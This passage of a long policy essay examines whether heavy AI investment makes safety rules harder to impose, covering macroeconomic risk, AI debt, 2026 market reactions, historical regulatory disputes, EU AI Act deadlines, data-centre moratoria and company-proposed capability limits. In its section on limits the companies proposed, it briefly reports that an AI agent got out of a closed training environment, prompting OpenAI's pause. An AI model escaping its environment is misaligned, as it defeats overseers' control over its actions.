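The research firm Capital Economics also expects slower growth without a recession, provided demand for AI services holds up. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, estimates a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth. He thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which make the equipment, would suffer more. His colleague Stephen Brown argues that data centres take so long to build that work on current projects would continue even if companies planned fewer new ones.

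Some safety rules would remove these cushions. A halt to all AI use would stop customers from buying AI services, and a moratorium that stopped half-built projects would end the work that Brown expects to continue. He lists data-centre restrictions and tighter financing as risks to investment. Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will fall in 2028 anyway, so people might blame a new rule introduced that year for a fall that was already expected.

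Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, the economist who projected $10.3tn of AI investment by 2032, is much more worried about the economy's dependence on AI investment. "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. He seems to be relying on AI's share of growth in late 2025, when the economy was growing slowly and nearly any rising category would have had a large share.

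Share prices are a better reason for pessimism. In *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, the Economic Policy Institute considers spending by households that own AI shares more important than the data centres. Chinn estimated in August that if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower (Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026)). He thought a fall of about 7% in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, between June and December would be enough to stop that growth in wealth.

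A crash could hurt the economy far more than a slowdown in AI investment. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites an estimate that a bust like the one after the dot-com boom would destroy over $20tn of household wealth. If people spend two cents less for each dollar they lose, as Josh Bivens assumes, consumer spending would fall by $400bn, or about 1.2% of GDP. That is more than half of a normal year's growth, before counting any fall in investment or lending.

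Ramzanali distinguishes a bust that mostly hurts the technology industry from an economy-wide crash like that of 2008. In a technology bust, companies stop building, firms that rent out chips fail and pension savings shrink. An economy-wide crash happens if losses on AI debt make banks and funds stop lending to other businesses. He thinks such a crash is possible because AI companies own stakes in one another and have borrowed in ways outsiders find hard to follow. However, part of his evidence is the claim that AI accounted for over 90% of growth in early 2025, which leaves out Furman's adjustment for what would have replaced it.

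In his account, the crash begins when investors stop believing that AI will earn enough to justify the spending. J.P. Morgan's analysts, whom he cites, think the industry will need $650bn a year in revenue, and consultants at Bain put the figure at $2tn. A safety rule could change investors' minds, but so could disappointing results. If AI shares are too expensive, they will probably fall at some point even without a rule, so a regulator who counted the whole fall as a cost of the rule would overstate that cost.

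Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare by protecting workers and refusing to bail out AI companies. He would expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs and turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud-computing service. If the government did rescue a company, he thinks it should get something in return, such as shares. Most of these measures would work equally well if a safety rule caused the job losses, so Congress could help the electrician without dropping the rule.

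### Debt and financial stability

The New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that AI companies' capital spending, including on data centres, began to exceed the cash from their operations in late 2025, and that they raised more than $100bn of new debt. By November 2026 the European Central Bank found that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had turned negative for most of the big American cloud companies (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

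Much of what the companies owe does not appear as debt in their accounts. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's estimate that eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, had more than $4tn of these off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter. American accounting rules let a company leave a lease off its balance sheet until the building or equipment comes into use, while the data centre's owner can already borrow against the promised rent. If earnings disappoint, the debt will gradually appear on the companies' books and their credit ratings may fall.

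The bank also worries about chipmakers that finance their own customers, which makes it hard to know how much demand is genuine. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) is more reassuring about lenders, reporting that European banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could lose money through funds and other non-bank lenders. Earnings at the cloud companies have also broadly matched expectations so far. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks moderate.

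These warnings support part of the argument from dependence, but they are also a reason to act early. If companies keep borrowing to build, stopping them will hurt the economy more each year. The European Central Bank warned that a debt-financed boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI succeeds, so a rule that slowed construction early might make a later bust smaller.

### A call to slow down, September 2026

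On Monday, September 14, 2026, investors had to consider a slowdown in AI. Two days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their most capable models so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, and Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell by 5.9%, its largest drop since July 1, according to the Taiwanese market report *AI安全擔憂引爆美晶片股大跌，拖累科技類股重挫* (方, 2026). Nvidia fell by 3.4%, but the S&P 500 fell by only 0.5%. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $500bn worldwide, according to a preliminary count in *芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒* (2026) from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

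The companies that buy the chips did better that morning. Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, while Amazon fell by 1.6%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop adding data centres and collect the returns on those they had. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which greatly increased its cash flow.

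Luria doubted that a real slowdown was coming, because no lab had announced a halt to training and he thought either all of them would slow or none would. A rule that covered every lab would let them slow together. That could benefit the cloud companies' shareholders, because each company could spend less without falling behind, while the chipmakers lost sales.

Other investors thought rules might help the industry. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) that "a credible safety framework makes the long-duration capex easier to underwrite", meaning that projects that take many years to pay off would be easier to finance. This could be true if a mild rule made a harsher one less likely. In the data-centre example, cutting the chance of the $8bn rule from 40% to 10% would add $1.2bn to expected earnings,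 so a mild rule that did this at a cost of $0.5bn would leave the owner better off.

Kratz gave no evidence that lenders had offered better terms because of safety rules, and he said that the real risk was "regulatory overreaction". Better evidence would be a fall in AI companies' borrowing costs after a government adopted a moderate rule. 李's *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？* reports that the investor Michael Burry suggested the safety warnings might be hype to hide slowing growth. If other investors agreed, some of Monday's fall came from worries about weak demand rather than about safety.

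The fall does not seem to have lasted long. *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the chip index's 3.6% drop on October 15 wiped out nearly a month of gains, so chip shares had been rising since soon after Amodei's statement. Spending didn't slow either. By the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were continuing with huge investment plans, and Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*).

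One day's share prices are weak evidence of what a safety rule would cost. Oil prices rose the same day, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt reached 5%, both of which can push shares down. Share prices also depend on how likely investors think an event is, and nobody knows what probability they had in mind. If the news caused the whole 5.9% fall by making a real slowdown 10 percentage points more likely, a slowdown that was sure to happen would cut the index by 59%. If the news made a slowdown 50 points more likely, the index would fall by about 12%.

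A loss for shareholders is also not the same as a loss for the economy. If Nvidia has to cut its prices, cloud companies pay less for chips. Even if American households had owned all of the $500bn that chip and hardware companies lost and never got it back, they would cut their spending by $10bn, or 0.03% of GDP, at Bivens's rate of two cents per dollar lost.

### The November sell-off

Shares fell much further in November. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 10% in the week to November 20, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and the companies in it lost more than $4tn in value. Croucher thought investors were reacting mainly to how companies were financing AI. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public in the largest offering ever, which tested how much investors would pay. Borrowing was expensive, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. Nvidia's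 shares fell 23% that week after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8bn.

Politics played some part. The analyst Dan Ives included the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections and the backlash against data centres in what he called a "perfect storm". Investors may have expected tighter limits on construction, but nobody has separated the effect of that fear from the effects of the other causes.

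The prospect of lower spending helped most of the big cloud companies in September. Shares in one of them, Alphabet, fell by about 12% on October 29, their worst day on record, after it reported more deeply negative cash flow and said it would keep investing heavily. A rule that slowed construction would have addressed investors' worry about higher spending, though it would have reduced chipmakers' sales.

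By the same two-cent estimate, a permanent loss of $4tn would cut American consumer spending by up to $80bn, or about a quarter of a percent of GDP. The loss may not be permanent, since Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and American share futures rebounded sharply.

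## When the argument has succeeded, and what that predicts for compute and capability rules

Falling share prices give a government reason to hesitate over a safety rule. Governments in earlier disputes also had reasons to hesitate, but some went ahead and gave investors nothing.

The table compares 14 of those disputes on five conditions that might explain how they ended:

- **Promise:** the government had made an explicit promise or given formal approval.
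- **Few losers:** the rule hit a small number of identifiable companies.
- **Harm disputed:** informed people disagreed about the harm that the rule addressed.
- **Dependants:** many workers or customers would have suffered if the rule had applied at once.
- **Old assets:** the rule reached things that companies had already built or bought.

| Case | Investors asked for | They got | Promise | Few losers | Harm disputed | Dependants | Old assets |
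| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skoal Bandits ban, UK | End of the ban, damages | Two years' delay | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cigarette rules, Uruguay | Withdrawal or compensation | Nothing | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Plain packaging, UK | Compensation | Nothing | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Telephone network rents, US | Higher rents | Nothing, but later an exemption for new networks | No | Yes | n/a | No | Yes |
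| Net neutrality, US | Repeal | Rule dropped | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Huawei and ZTE removal, US | Money | Money and extra time | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei removal, UK | Time | Time | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Coal plant pollution limits, US | Exemption | Exemption with no end date | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity competition, US | Recovery of stranded costs | Money from customers | Partly | Partly | n/a | Partly | Yes |
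| Lignite exit, Germany | Money | Up to €4.35bn | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coal ban, Netherlands | Compensation | Nothing beyond the notice in the law | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| 35% coal limit, Netherlands | Compensation | €497.1m | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Wind farm stop-work orders, US | Permission to resume | Permission to resume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| H20 export licences, US | Grace period | No grace period, but an easier rule within months | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

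"n/a" means the rule was not meant to prevent a harm. Some of the other entries are debatable, especially those for dependants.

### Testing the conditions

Two of the conditions held at least partly in every case, so they cannot explain why some investors did better than others. A rule on old assets is probably what gives investors something to complain about. The losers don't have to be few. The Californian car owners who defeated a plan to retrofit their cars in the 1960s were numerous, but each could see who would pay.

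Disputed harm fits the cases better. Net neutrality, the wind farms and the H20 are the only cases with a plain "Yes" in that column, and the only ones in which a government or court abandoned or relaxed the measure itself. None of those decisions rested on money already spent. The FCC repealed net neutrality because of its effect on future investment, and the wind developers won because the government's reasons were weak. The Trump administration's repeal of tighter mercury limits on coal plants, which is not in the table, is an exception, because few scientists doubt that mercury is harmful.

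Where people agreed about the harm but workers or customers depended on the asset, the rule usually stayed and investors got some relief. American coal plants kept their exemption because people needed the electricity, and Germany paid its lignite companies partly to secure an orderly closure. Neither reason applied to the tobacco companies, which got almost nothing.

The length of notice, rather than dependants, explains why the Dutch government paid coal plants for one restriction but not for the other.

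Explicit promises are rare and help most in court. The wind farms had federal permits, and judges let all of them resume work. Outside court a promise can help much less, as the buyers of Argentina's telephone network found within five months.

The outcome also depends on who decides. Courts or arbitrators decided the three tobacco cases, the telephone rents and the Dutch coal ban, and in all five they upheld the government's power to make the rule. Ministers, legislators or regulators settled the two Huawei cases, the American coal exemption, the electricity charges, the German exit and the Dutch limit, and in all six investors got money, time or an exemption. Part of this difference comes from selection, because a company that gets what it wants from a minister has no reason to sue. Still, a company with large sunk costs should expect more from a legislature than from a judge.

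### How much the cases can support

Fourteen cases are too few to test five conditions properly. Even if each condition could only hold or not hold, there would be 32 possible combinations, and some pattern would appear by chance. The cases are also not independent, since RWE alone was a party to three of them.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because they are well documented only for being expensive, reaching a court or attracting researchers. If a minister dropped an idea after a call from an industry, there may be no record, so the table probably understates how often the argument wins. Anyone who judges whether workers "depended" on an asset already knows how the dispute ended, which makes it easy to see dependence where investors won.

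### Why owners of old assets lobby harder

Governments tend to protect declining industries, such as steel, textiles and shipbuilding, more than growing ones. This is puzzling because growing industries have more money to spend on lobbying. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, explain it with sunk costs. If a growing industry wins a favour from the government, new firms enter and compete the extra profit away. In a declining industry, nobody will pay the sunk cost of entry, so the existing firms keep what they win.

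Suppose a data centre costs $10bn, and companies keep building until a new centre earns just $10bn. If the owners obtain a tax break worth $1bn per centre, more companies build until each centre's earnings fall back to $10bn, so the owners gain nothing from their lobbying. If a safety rule has instead cut earnings to $8bn, the same tax break raises them to $9bn. That is still too little to attract a newcomer, so the owners keep all of it. They could gain up to $2bn per centre before anyone else had a reason to build.

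Some evidence supports this. In early work on American lobbying, Baldwin, Robert-Nicoud and a colleague found that a fall in demand did not by itself significantly affect how much an industry spent on lobbying. In some versions of their analysis, it did when the industry also had a lot of sunk capital.

Other economists explain the pattern without sunk costs. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe Anne Krueger's argument that a subsidy to a declining industry saves the jobs of particular people, while nobody can yet name the people who would get jobs in a growing one. They also review a model by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Of 100 workers, 55 are in an industry that a reform would hurt and 45 in one that it would help. The reform would move 15 workers from the first to the second, so 60 would end up in the industry that gains. But none of the 55 knows who will move, and each has only a 27%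 chance. A majority may therefore oppose a reform that would leave a majority better off. This describes the electrician's position better than the chip owner's.

The theory implies that AI companies gain little from lobbying while they expect large profits and keep building, because newcomers would share any favours they won. They have much more reason to lobby if a harsh rule or a bust pushes the value of existing data centres below the cost of new ones. Capital Economics already expects AI investment to fall in 2028. Companies may therefore make the argument from past spending most forcefully after the boom, when they are building less.

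Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud add that growing industries will also lobby hard if something keeps newcomers out. A limit on total compute that gave existing owners free permits would keep newcomers out, so some owners who now oppose any limit might come to support that one.

### Acting early or building capacity first

If companies resist regulation more once they have invested, governments might do better to act before then. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of timing such controls in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive.

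Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to act early to build a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine chips that cannot run training above a set size, a global register of chips and quotas on chip production. They think the chance to build it may last only a few years. Their urgency comes from a forecast that AI could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, and has little to do with the politics of investment. But investment gives them another reason to hurry, because owners of chips sold without the controls will later ask for exemptions.

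In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend holding off on restrictions and spending heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. They want reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and definitions that an agency can update. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and that bad rules are hard to remove. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also think these measures would cost companies very little. Under the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months.

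Both sides agree that a government that waits until harm is unmistakable will act too late. Winter and Bullock say this is because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They say less about Collingridge's other problem, that rules become harder to impose over time. Most of the spending forecast through 2030 has not happened yet, so a rule that would meet mild opposition today could meet much more by then.

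However, opposition of this kind does not grow forever. If servers last about six years, most of those that companies own today will be gone by 2033. A government that misses its chance to regulate one generation of chips gets another with the next, although buildings, leases and customers' habits last longer.

A conditional rule would satisfy part of both arguments. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then commitments", which take effect only if a specified event occurs. A government could announce now that it will impose a particular restriction if tests show that models have a particular dangerous capability. It would then not be restricting anything on a guess, and investors who built after the announcement could not say that the restriction surprised them. FERC used its 1994 cut-off date for stranded costs in a similar way. However, investors must believe the announcement, and governments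 have already moved some dates for AI rules.

Winter and Bullock also defend their approach as politically realistic. They wrote on April 20, 2026, that sweeping measures such as a moratorium on data-centre construction had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". Governor Hochul ordered New York's moratorium 12 weeks later. Her executive order lasts one year and covers a single state, so they were not completely wrong, but it is a reason to distrust confident claims about which AI rules are politically possible.

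### The European Union's extra time

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gives companies three kinds of relief for products already on the market, including two later deadlines. Developers that released a general-purpose model before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. If a system that generates synthetic images, sound or text was on sale before August 2026, its company had four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking that output.

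The third kind concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system already in use when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Existing American coal boilers had the same kind of exemption.

The European Commission's *Recital 177* gives legal certainty, time to adapt and avoiding market disruption as the official reasons for the high-risk exemption. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, defends the extra time for general-purpose models on the ground that compliance takes significant time and effort. None of these reasons depends on what companies had already spent, although the relief does protect that spending.

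In July 2026 the EU also postponed the high-risk duties themselves, which were due to start on August 2. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date risked significantly increasing implementation costs. Companies had yet to pay those costs, and the preamble did not give sunk investment as a reason for the delay.

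The postponement also enlarged the exemption. The cut-off for existing systems is now the day the duties start, so a recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The new regulation also makes clear that if a company has put one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical exempt units afterward. Coal plants stayed exempt for decades, but the number of exempt plants did not grow. The main safeguard is that a significant design change ends the exemption, and software companies usually want to change their products. But some may put off improvements, including safer designs, to keep it.

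Older general-purpose models got no further extension, although they cost the most to develop of all the systems the Act covers.

### Data-centre moratoria

New York's moratorium, ordered by the governor, halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The legislature had already passed a 12-month freeze on permits in early June, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026).

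Hochul's order exempts projects with complete permit applications, whose developers have usually spent more than those who have just started planning. Past investment was not among the stated reasons for the pause.

A separate New York bill would go further. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reports that it would make large data centres buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that it could affect existing sites. Legislators have set the bill aside while the moratorium lasts. New York stopped future projects first and left existing ones for later, as the theory of sunk capital would predict, but it is also sensible to finish the study before writing permanent rules.

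*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared New York's action would embolden Democrats in other states. Few states followed at first. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found other governors and legislators hesitant in August, although most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In October, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium. That month a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year ban.

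These measures have had little effect on construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to switch on in 2027. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that power shortages and other constraints are holding up further projects. Moratoriums are easiest to pass in places where nobody has started building, which is also where they stop the least construction.

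### Limits that the companies proposed

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

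The proposed measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of eight is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from eight equally likely options. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

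Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They want the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a closed training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

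Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

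Both companies accepted a delay despite enormous spending commitments, and OpenAI complained about its rivals rather than its idle chips. This fits the calculation that a short halt to training strands very little investment. The delays are weaker evidence about binding rules, because a company that pauses voluntarily can choose when the pause starts and ends.

### Predictions

So far, sunk investment has seldom been the stated reason for weakening an AI rule. The predictions below run to the end of 2030. They assume that experts still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and that governments make no explicit promises to AI companies about safety rules.

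**Thresholds for new models** should easily survive the sunk-investment argument, because data centres can keep running under them. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have already passed transparency laws for frontier developers. Governments that add stricter duties will probably give existing models a year or two to comply, as the EU did.

A bigger threat to thresholds is that training compute is becoming a poor measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on research or compute, which they think would cover five to ten American firms. Heavy investment would then bring a company under the rule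 instead of helping it escape. The prediction would be wrong if a government repealed a threshold because of money already spent on data centres, or permanently exempted existing frontier models.

With **approval before release**, a developer can point to a specific finished model and the money it has already spent on training it. But nobody depends on an unreleased model yet, and when nobody depended on a product, investors have succeeded only if its harm was in dispute. Regulators will probably refuse few finished models outright, and most disagreements will end in a delay or conditions on use. Developers who sue should do best where the regulator authorised the training run and then changed its mind. It would count against this prediction if regulators refused several models from leading companies and kept them off the market for a year or more, or if a government reimbursed a developer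 for its training costs.

Governments will probably set **capability ceilings** above the models already on sale, if they adopt them at all. Such a ceiling would take nothing from customers and strand little investment, so it would be easy to accept. The main fight would come when companies reached it. They would argue that they had built data centres expecting models to keep improving, and would press regulators to judge their safeguards adequate. OpenAI's version already provides for loosening the ceiling. A perplexity limit might also miss the gains that models make from using more compute when answering.

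This prediction would be wrong if a government set a ceiling below a model already in use and kept it there for a year without paying the developer. It would also be wrong if companies rejected even a high ceiling mainly because of what they had spent.

The argument should be strongest against **limits on total compute**. A tight limit would switch off working chips, even in data centres that had done nothing dangerous, which would hurt a few large owners and disrupt their customers. A government that wants a limit is more likely to restrict the production or sale of new chips, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, and to exempt or pay the owners of existing ones. A serious accident could make the harm much harder to dispute, but the coal cases suggest that owners would still get time or money. The clearest evidence against this prediction would be a country that made owners idle a tenth of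 its AI chips for a year without relief.

**Construction moratoria** will probably spread to more states but spare projects that already have permits. Congress is unlikely to pass a national moratorium like the one in the Sanders bill, which would stop half-built data centres, unless it exempts them. This prediction would be wrong if a state halted permitted projects and courts allowed it, or if Congress passed the Sanders bill unchanged. If a state ended its moratorium early because of what developers had already spent there, the sunk-investment argument would be stronger than the record so far suggests.

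A binding pause would probably cover the training of new models but not the use of existing ones, and last months rather than years. Companies would object mainly that rivals, especially in China, would catch up, so the outcome would depend on whether those rivals had to stop too. Past investment would become the main objection only if the pause also covered use or lasted so long that companies could not pay their lenders.

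An agreement that bound every serious competitor would be a good test of this prediction. If companies then dropped their opposition, competition was the real obstacle. If they still refused and cited their chips and debts, sunk investment would matter much more than predicted here.
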